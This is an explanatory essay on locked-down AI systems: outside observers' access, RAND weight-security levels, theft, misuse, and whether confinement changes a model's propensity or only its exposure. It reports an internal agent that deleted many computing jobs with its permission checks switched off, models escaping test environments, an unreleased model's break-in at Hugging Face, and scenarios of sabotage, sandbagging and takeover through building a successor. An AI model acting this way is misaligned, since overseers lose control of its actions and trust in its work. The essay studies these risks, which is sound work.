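# Locked-down AI systems seen from outside: what secure custody changes and what an observer can tell

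## What is a locked-down AI system, and who is looking at it from outside?

A locked-down AI system is a model whose holder restricts what it can reach, who may use it, or who can get the files that make it up. Such restrictions have become common for the most capable models. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, initially offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The US government had asked for the limited start, and OpenAI had told it which partners were taking part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Developers also run powerful models in-house. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, looked at the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Other models run on classified government networks. Restrictions like these keep out thieves and careless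 users, but also most of the people who might check whether the model is safe.

### The model and the system around it

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, first on a huge body of text and then on graded examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Once training stops, the weights determine how probable each possible output is for any input, so anyone who copies them has the model.

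The input is the prompt. The user types part of it, and the operator usually adds a system prompt, which the user does not see and which contains standing instructions such as "answer questions about this bank's products and nothing else". The operator may also connect tools, which are other software the model can use, such as a web search, a program that runs code, or a payment system. Safeguards, only some of which are in the weights, limit what the model will do for people. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited help with cyberattacks, and also used checks that run while it generates an answer, signals from users' accounts, and monitoring.

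The model is the weights, and the system is the weights plus everything the operator has put around them. People nearly always interact with the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) shows why the difference matters with an imagined incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The fault may be in the weights, because somebody tampered with the training data. It may equally be outside them, because somebody planted a false document in the store that the assistant searches or slipped instructions into a prompt, or because the check on the payment tool is weak. The firm can go through its logs and replay the conversations, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether the training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs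 has to work backwards from them and reaches a much less certain conclusion.

The regulator in this story has black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the ability to inspect the weights and the activity inside the model as it computes an answer. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also count the ability to retrain the model as part of white-box access. They use a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results. They point out that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it; a refusal looks the same whichever of them produced it.

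"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, but the literature uses the term inconsistently. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to logs, prompts and tool records without any view of the internals. It is usually clearer to list what an observer has access to.

### Confinement, access control and custody

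The term "locking down" a model covers three separate arrangements. Confinement limits what a system can reach or send out, for instance by removing its internet connection. Access control is the set of rules on who may use, change or copy the model. Custody concerns who physically and legally holds the weights.

Each can exist without much of the others. Someone who downloads a freely published model and runs it on a laptop with no network connection has confined that copy, although anyone in the world may use the same model and thousands of people hold the weights. Suppose instead that a developer licenses its weights to forty universities on condition that only registered staff use them. That is access control, but forty institutions now hold the weights and any of them may connect the model to the web. An ordinary commercial chatbot is the reverse case. The weights stay on the company's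 servers, while anyone with an email address can use the system and its tools roam the internet all day. (The separation is not perfectly clean, since a company that keeps sole custody must at least have a rule against copying.)

The three also address different risks. Secure custody is meant to protect against theft, the main focus of the graded security levels that specialists have drawn up for AI developers. Access control deals with the wrong people using the model. Confinement deals with what the system itself might do or disclose, a problem that a computer scientist described more than fifty years ago.

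Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it passed none of the data back to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. The program could encode a few bits of the data in the bill it issues, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could read the signal from changes in speed. Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical". Heَ instead proposed weaker rules. Any program that the confined program calls must itself be confined or trusted, and the customer, not the program, must determine what goes into the bill and into side effects such as the load on the machine. Where that would take too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much leaks.

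Lampson wrote that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program" but a constraint that somebody puts on the program while it runs. This applies directly to AI, as does his distinction between leaking and the danger that a program may "not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical remedy for the second danger short of certifying the program, but took some comfort that a customer who gets wrong outputs at least has them as evidence. This is less reassuring with a language model, because the fault may appear only on inputs that the customer never sends.

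### Five observers

An outside observer is anyone who judges a system without the custodian's knowledge of it. That description fits people in very different positions.

The public has no access to the system and relies on what the developer, testers and the press publish. The developer decides much of what is published, and its reasons for withholding information are not all self-serving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

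An ordinary user has black-box access on a small scale, with every safeguard switched on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that guardrails can mask what the model is able to do without them, and that limits on the number of queries may leave too small a sample for statistics. If a system does something harmful in one reply out of 10,000, a user who sends 20 messages a day would wait 500 days, on average, to see it. The provider may also replace the model under the same name without telling anyone, so a user may be talking to different weights today than last month.

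A tester who can send many queries does better, because the same fault should appear about ten times in 100,000 replies. Testers may also get versions that the public does not. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of that family, OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought, the working a model writes out before its answer. METR had all of this through an API, an interface that lets one program send queries to another, so it still could not see the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

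A tester needs more than the ability to query a model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. Time is often short. For example, the testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers still decide how much a tester gets.

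Researchers disagree about how much this kind of testing is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit that is guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that black-box access is not enough, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the auditor's choice of inputs affects the result. "Guaranteed" also seems too strong, since the evidence is sure to be faithful only if the system in use is the same as the one tested and the model behaves the same way whether or not there are signs of a test.

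An embedded assessor works inside the developer. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

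OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they may receive source code, training data, monitoring records and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review one set of OpenAI's internal tests.

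The gaps in embedded assessors' access mostly concern people. An assessor can have a model's checkpoints and still not know what employees are discussing. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack and can speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for such work exist yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a further condition from Apollo, which cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

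The custodian holds the weights and can use every white-box method on them, but this access does not guarantee understanding, and a custodian may be unsure whether its own model is safe. The custodian is also not always the developer. It may have the weights without the training data, and then it lacks the history that might explain an odd behaviour.

### One model in four settings

Heron is an invented model whose weights stay the same throughout this example. Its developer first offers it as a public service, with web search and a strict filter on questions about hacking. The developer loosens that filter for vetted partners, mostly security firms. Inside the company, engineers let Heron write and run code on company computers. Finally, a government agency runs a copy on a classified network, with the agency's own system prompt and documents and no internet connection. The five observers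 would see roughly the following.

| Observer | Public service | Vetted partners | Internal use only | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Published reports, users' stories, the press | Published reports and whatever partners may disclose | Perhaps a risk report, perhaps not even the name | Perhaps the news that a contract exists |
| Ordinary user | Outputs behind the strict filter | Outputs behind the looser filter; partners' staff only | Outputs and actions in daily work; employees only | Outputs that users may not discuss; cleared officials only |
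| Tester with many queries | Many outputs, sometimes from an unfiltered version | The same, if the developer agrees | Nothing without an invitation | Nothing without clearance; otherwise only Heron as it runs elsewhere |
| Embedded assessor | Checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, within an agreed scope | The same, with perhaps some records of partners' use | The same, with perhaps some records of internal use | The developer's records; probably nothing of the agency's use |
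| Custodian | Weights, training history, logs | The same, but not what partners do with the outputs | Weights, training history, logs | The agency has its copy and the logs; the developer has the training history |

The exact contents would depend on the contracts, especially in the last column, where knowledge of Heron is split between two organisations and possibly neither has all of it. In general, Heron has users in every column, but they become fewer and less free to talk from left to right. The number of observers also has little to do with how much Heron can do. Millions watch the public service, where it can search the web and answer questions, but hardly any outsiders watch it inside the company, where it runs code on the machines that may build its successor.

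A finding from one column does not automatically apply to the next, either. If a tester reports that Heron on the public service never helps with an intrusion, the filter may be the only reason, and the security firms have a different filter. If the refusals come from the weights, the agency's copy has the same tendency, though a different system prompt and different documents might still lead it to behave differently.

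Does moving Heron from the public service to the classified network make the model safer, or does it only change who can use it and what it can access? And could anyone with less access than the custodian tell a safe Heron from an unsafe one by watching its behavior?

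## What does strong security protect against, and what does it leave alone?

Most work on securing AI models is about preventing someone from copying the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, supplied the terms for this work. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways of getting at the weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. It does not cover tampering with a model, misusing it through the ordinary service, or stealing anything other than weights. A developer could therefore reach the top of RAND's security scale even if its model harms its users.

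### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and described a security level that would probably stop each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Access only for people who need it; multifactor authentication; standard commercial security products |
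| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; encryption whenever weights move; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of defence |
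| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no phones or other devices near the weights; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

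Up to SL3, security mostly means applying known good practice everywhere and giving few people access to the weights. SL4 requires a different approach because states stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND therefore advises defenders at this level to stop trusting software at the critical points and to build the limits into hardware.

A limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in under half an hour over a line that carries ten gigabits a second. If the hardware limits the line to ten megabits a second, the copy takes more than eighteen days, which gives the defenders that long to notice. The slower line still carries about 200,000 words a second, enough for several thousand people to receive answers at once. RAND's experts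 disagreed strongly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others expected it to fail and to severely disrupt legitimate use.

They agreed closely on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from believing that SL3 would keep out any attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the model a top priority. SL4 and SL5 are better read as informed estimates than as tested standards. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 could not be achieved with existing products. Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has offered a first set of requirements for data centres, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

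### Where developers stood in 2026

No leading developer claimed in 2026 to be able to stop a determined state. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said the company aimed to protect its strongest models against most attackers who do not work for a state, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The ten main controls it listed include limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary from ai.rud.is, reports that this position had not changed by August, when Anthropic wrote that no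 frontier developer met the higher standard of stopping such attackers.

Google DeepMind stopped at a similar point. In April 2026 it raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. An outside estimate roughly matches both companies' levels. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

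Anthropic thinks the industry will need stronger security. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can stand in for the scarce specialists needed to create new biological weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. The company adds that it cannot commit to this independently of what its competitors do. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets July 2027 as the target for a broad hardening of its systems, even though it considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up such research as soon as early 2027.

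The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which concerns an earlier version of the policy, argues that the company was probably not meeting even its existing standard. Amazon and Google, among others, offer Anthropic's model, Claude, through their cloud services. The essay argues that spies inside either firm could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their employer's business. Anthropic says it defends against corporate spies but excludes sophisticated insiders, and it is unclear which category these people belong to. How they are classified greatly affects how much protection Anthropic's promise offers.

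### Theft

RAND's levels most directly address the threat from outsiders who want the file. Keeping fewer copies gives them fewer targets, encryption makes a copied file useless without the key, and slow network connections give defenders time to react.

Securing the weights file does much less against people who imitate a model without touching the file. In distillation, an attacker sends a model many prompts and trains another model on the answers, so that it behaves somewhat like the first. The attacker can do this as a paying customer. Anthropic's countermeasures include replacing some of the model's visible reasoning with a summary, which leaves less to learn from, but ai.rud.is quotes the company as saying they are "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. Ideas are even harder to protect. A thief needs a fast connection or a lot of time to take the weights, but RAND's *Securing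 AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the methods behind them.

Insiders can steal the weights without breaking in, so at SL3 and above a developer reduces the number of people who can reach them and gives everyone else an interface that runs the model without handing over the file. Most jobs at an AI company don't require the file itself. Requiring a second person's approval also means that a thief needs an accomplice. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* recounts that the US National Security Agency adopted a similar rule for sensitive decisions after Edward Snowden's leaks. Experts in RAND's study disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought so sharp a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

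Theft of a model is a safety problem as well as a financial one because the thief gets the model without most of the things that made it safe to offer. Filters and monitors run alongside the model, so the thief can leave them switched off. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights take a little more effort to remove. The thief can do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a fairly small set of chosen examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that the best available defences only make this more laborious. They were writing about models with published weights, thousands of which already circulate in versions retrained to stop refusing.

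Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

Two of Anthropic's models show how much can depend on filters, which a thief who stole only the weights would not get. The company sells Claude Fable 5 generally and offers Claude Mythos 5, which is better at attacking computer systems than its predecessors, by invitation only. According to ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's.

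The developer also cannot take back a stolen model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, which people download more than three million times a month. A stolen model is just as hard to recall, and the developer may not know that someone has taken it. Theft also has none of the benefits of publication, since only the thief can study the stolen model.

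### Misuse

Someone who wants a model's help with a crime usually needs an account, not the weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes abuse of several Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Stronger security for the weights would not have stopped customers from making harmful requests. Refusals, filters and identity checks reduce this kind of misuse. Looking for patterns across many requests also helps, because an attack may consist of steps that each look harmless. Secure custody helps indirectly by keeping these safeguards in place.

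When a developer checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, stealing the model's weights becomes more attractive by comparison. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gives this as one reason to expect weight security to get harder. A company that tightens its public service may therefore need to strengthen its weight security as well.

Identity checks don't stop authorised users from misusing their access. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had been using models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the contractors had had access to for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of the tip. The contractors never reached the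 weights, so the incident was not a security failure by RAND's measure.

A larger failure, also involving contractors, lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, all the traffic from outside workers who gave feedback on Claude's answers ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, this involved about 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms, and 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. That is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic had to reconstruct what the filters should have recorded.

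The main defence here is rules about who may use which version, and logs of what those people do. Both have to cover senior people too. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate major research, companies have controls that bind every employee "up to and including the company's CEO".

### Errors and bad aims

Preventing the theft of a model does not prevent the model's own errors. A wrong dose in a medical answer is equally wrong on an isolated server. Confinement can limit the damage by keeping the model away from anything it could break, but this protection ends wherever somebody gives it real work. One of Anthropic's internal agents (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the company cannot confirm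 this because its monitoring did not cover the agent, and people found out only because of the deletion. Security against outsiders would not have prevented the deletion, since the agent and the jobs were both inside the company's systems. The agent was running with its permission checks switched off, and Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented that bypass.

Some measures against thieves also work against a model with harmful aims of its own. If the model tried to send its weights elsewhere, a slow outbound connection would delay it. But the model could also do harm without leaving, by writing code with hidden faults or deliberately doing poor work when asked to test its successor. That output would go out through the approved channel to people who wanted it. Anthropic treats misaligned models, meaning models whose aims conflict with their developers' intentions,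 as a separate threat with its own remedies. The company recommends some combination of restricting what models can reach, reviewing their code, monitoring them, and gathering evidence that they are either unable or not inclined to commit sabotage.

Containment and monitoring are less mature than door locks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that test environments had failed to contain models that year and that some Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic stated in its August report that its automated monitors read all of some kinds of internal traffic but only about one in 5,000 exchanges of the least monitored kind.

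### Isolation against usefulness

Isolating the model completely might not avoid these problems. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines a similar idea, an "oracle" AI that affects the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. An oracle is useful only if people read its answers and act on them, and those actions affect the world.

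The amount of output matters a good deal. If a system may answer only yes or no, each answer carries at most one bit of information, so twenty answers can single out one possibility among about a million. A false "yes" when engineers ask whether a bridge is safe could still kill people, but the engineers chose the question and can check the answer against their own calculations.

When a system writes code for people to run, it chooses every bit of the program, and a modest program of 50 kilobytes contains 400,000 bits. Whoever runs the program also gives it the power to read files or send messages. A reviewer may miss a flaw in it, and computability theory shows that no general method can determine in advance what every possible program will do. This system is more useful than one that only answers yes or no. The yes-or-no system could produce the same program only by answering about 400,000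 questions about it, and by then the restriction on its answers would have achieved nothing. A limit on each answer therefore does little without a limit on the total, like Lampson's cap on leaks.

Counting bits doesn't measure whether people can check an answer without trusting its source. The prime factors of a 600-digit number take hundreds of digits to write down, yet any computer can check them by multiplying. Business strategy has no such test. Isolation therefore reduces a system's usefulness least where answers are easy to check, but people will also pay for uses where checking is hard.

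Locking up the weights involves a milder trade-off, since users can get the model's answers without having the weights. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, compares the ideal arrangement to a deep vault with well-understood channels for legitimate traffic. The burden falls mainly on the people who build the model. If fewer of them can see the weights or each other's results, fewer can spot a problem or contribute an idea. Brundage thinks that a measure that slowed research by half would be untenable for any company with competitors a few months behind. He also argues that the leading American companies can't use some classic methods, such as requiring a security clearance for everyone involved, because they depend on many people who are not citizens. Nevo replies, in an interview with AI Frontiers, that SL5 would impose its harshest rules only on the small groups who work directly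 with the weights.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It has not published the result, but it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, so it presumably considers the loss acceptable for at least part of its work.

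### Does tighter security help overall?

The case for tighter security is mainly that if rivals cannot copy a new model, its developer has longer to find faults in it before somebody less careful has the same abilities. The developer can also withdraw the model or repair its filters, which it cannot do for copies outside its control.

The case against strong security starts with how it raises the stakes of a race. Suppose one country gets eighteen months ahead of another. If the second country can steal the weights after three months, the lead lasts only three months. Strong security preserves the full lead, which makes first place more valuable and second place worse, because the loser can no longer catch up by theft. Both changes give the competitors a reason to hurry, perhaps by skipping tests.

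But a secure lead also gives the leader time for safety work. A developer that is eighteen months ahead can devote six of them to it, while one that expects to lose its lead in three months has little time to spare. Security might therefore speed up a race while the outcome is open and slow it down once one developer is clearly ahead. Nobody has measured either effect, and both depend on competitors believing that the security will hold against a state. In 2026 the developers themselves said that it would not. The argument about safeguards is stronger because it applies as much to theft by criminal groups as by rival powers, and good SL3 security already provides some protection against criminal groups.

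Tight security may also shut out critics. Published weights let researchers study a model without anyone's permission, and Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a release that allowed independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Security also gives custodians a respectable reason to withhold information, and official secrecy strengthens that reason when the custodian is a government. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic again listed its ten controls in August but redacted its reservations about six of them, without revealing which six. The redacted text would have been useful both to attackers and to anyone trying to judge whether the controls work.

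This drawback is partly avoidable. A developer can let critics test the weights on its own machines without giving them a copy. RAND itself warned against leaving such decisions entirely to companies, because the peculiar views of one security team could affect people far outside the organisation.

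## Does confinement change how safe a model is, or only how it is used?

Moving a model to a more secure building does not change its weights, so the model remains as likely to give any particular output for a given input. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts on a public website will do so at the same rate in a sealed data centre, if nobody retrains the model and the operator keeps the same settings for choosing among likely outputs. The move does change which inputs the model receives, which tools it can use and what its outputs can affect. These changes can greatly reduce harm, but they can also increase it.

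### Propensity and exposure

A model's propensity is how likely it is to act in a given way in a given situation. Its exposure is how often such situations come up and how much damage a bad act could do in them. The expected harm over a day, or any other period, adds up all the situations that the model might meet:

expected harm = sum over situations of (frequency × propensity × damage)

For example, if a situation comes up 1,000 times a day, the model acts badly in 1% of those cases, and each bad act costs $50, that situation adds $500 a day to the total.

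Each kind of lockdown changes a different part of this sum, but none changes the propensity. Access control changes the frequencies, because vetted engineers send fewer requests for malware than the general public does. Confinement mostly reduces the damage, since a model with no connection to the payment system cannot empty an account, whatever it writes. Secure custody stops thieves from running their own copies, whose use would add new situations to the sum.

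The damage also depends on whether anyone catches the bad act in time. According to the newsletter writer Zvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats this as a separate factor. The company multiplies the probability of misaligned behaviour by the expected harm and by the fraction of that harm that nothing prevents. Zvi calls this an accounting identity, true by definition but of doubtful use because nobody can measure the terms. His objection is fair if the goal is a single number for the risk, but the breakdown is more useful for working out which term a safety measure changes.

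Moving a model can also change its overall rate of bad behaviour, because that rate is an average over the situations in which the model is used. Suppose that Heron, the invented model with four settings, gives harmful answers to one in 1,000 questions about hacking and to one in a million other questions. On the public service, where 1% of questions concern hacking, about 11 answers in a million are harmful. At an agency where half the questions concern hacking, about 500 in a million are. An official who relied on the public figure would underestimate the agency's rate by a factor of about 45, even though both places run the same weights.

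### One bad act in 100,000

Suppose a model acts badly in one task in 100,000, whatever the task. As a public service handling 10 million tasks a day, it acts badly about 100 times a day. If its developer then withdraws it and uses it for 10,000 internal tasks a day, it acts badly about once every ten days. The number of incidents falls a thousandfold, even though the model is just as likely to act badly on any given task.

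Whether the harm has also fallen a thousandfold depends on the tasks. If each bad act in the public service does one unit of damage, the total is 100 units a day. Each bad act by the internal model would have to do 1,000 units of damage to match that, which is implausible for ordinary office work.

But suppose the internal tasks include preparing the data for the company's next model, and one bad act there doubles the next model's propensity for bad acts, to two in 100,000 tasks. At 10 million tasks a day, that model commits 100 extra bad acts a day. Over six months, the single internal act leads to about 18,000 units of damage. If one internal bad act in eighteen had this result, confining the first model would not have reduced the total damage.

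The doubling is an invented figure, and a single act would probably do much less, since developers test a new model before they release it. But the break-even point is the ratio of the two task volumes, so it doesn't depend on that guess. Cutting a model's use by a factor of 1,000 reduces total harm unless the average bad act becomes more than 1,000 times as damaging. Confinement therefore helps a lot with a model that answers customers' emails and possibly much less with one that helps to build its successor.

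In a similar case in April 2026, propensity and exposure appeared to move in opposite directions. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, yet put the overall risk higher than for its previous models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* attributes this to the greater harm that more capable models can do if they fail.

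### Is safety in the model or in the system?

Safety engineers usually treat safety as a property of a whole system. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers specified. The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, is a standard example. Investigators concluded that the unfolding of its legs had probably produced a false touchdown signal, and that the software had responded by shutting off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The software did what its specification required, and the fault was in how the parts worked together.

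*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a related argument that defences against AI misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but is otherwise an ordinary email. The model that writes it has no access to the malicious content behind the link, so it could refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all. Likewise, a would-be bioterrorist would ask mostly about ordinary biology, and a propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later.

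In terms of the formula, their argument is that a model's propensity can depend only on its input. If a marketing firm and a fraudster send identical requests, the model must treat them alike, even though the damage will be very different. Training can't fix this, but a rule about who gets an account might.

In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover takes the system view further, arguing that if a system can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", it doesn't matter how smart the model is or what it is "thinking". This is true of hot dogs because little depends on the answer, and Snover accepts that the stakes of an application transform its risk. A system that could output only "tumour" or "no tumour" would be just as restricted, but a model that tended to miss tumours could kill people.

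The opposite view is that safety has to be in the model, because people who steal a model's weights don't get its filters and monitors, and companies can switch those off, while the effects of training stay in the weights until someone retrains them. The definition of misalignment that Zvi quotes from Anthropic's August report is close to this view. Under that definition, misalignment is a hidden property of a computation that a model performs in a particular context, and it includes scheming that affects the output even if the output looks harmless.

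In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed some exceptions. For example, they think a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material because it is harmful however it is used. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to models that game their tests.

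Much of this disagreement disappears once the two sides say whether they mean expected harm or the model's propensity to cause harm. Confinement can change expected harm, which depends on the whole system and which nobody can calculate from the weights alone, but it does not change the model's propensity.

The distinction is especially important for locked-down systems because lockdown changes the mix of risks. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, where the model lacks information about the user's purpose. Vetting users removes much of that risk. More of the remaining risk comes from the model doing something harmful during legitimate work, when it often has the relevant context because it is reading the files and running the commands itself. The argument for looking beyond the model is therefore weaker inside a locked-down facility than on a public website.

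### Should the strongest models stay inside?

By November 2026 this had become a practical question for the leading developers. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies.

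One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use and offer outsiders some of the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. By then, one unreleased model had helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and others had been responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Employees at both companies feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

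The mid-2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding models back, but it gives a good account of the reasons for doing so. Delay probably reduces the near-term risk that criminals will use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also gives defenders time to prepare, if the developer lets them use stronger models than attackers can get. Withholding a model stops rivals from using it for their own AI research or training their models on its answers. An AI trying to seize power would also need to be more capable to succeed from inside one company than from a public service.

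The essay nevertheless tentatively favors public release. The main concern is that a company will use an internal model to build the next one. If the internal model has bad aims, it may pass them on, and careful testing before the successor's public release could then come too late. A large gap between internal and public models also concentrates power and leaves everyone else less time to understand what is coming. Mythos, for instance, went into internal use on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had not released it publicly four months later. The essay recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it favors public release before the company uses them for that research.

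The essay warns that a misaligned AI could take over after building its successor, an outcome that depends on several steps nobody has observed in full. Releasing a model would not directly reduce the danger from its internal use, because the company would keep using it. The benefit would come from what outsiders learned about its faults. But delaying public release does nothing by itself about what the model does inside the company, and it works best where the main danger is misuse by the public.

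A company may give an internal model more tools and wider permissions than any customer would get, as Heron's developer did, so an internal model is not necessarily confined.

### The risks of internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them. These systems may have weaker safeguards, wider permissions and less testing than the public versions. They may also help build their successors, and people outside would have no warning signs if something went wrong.

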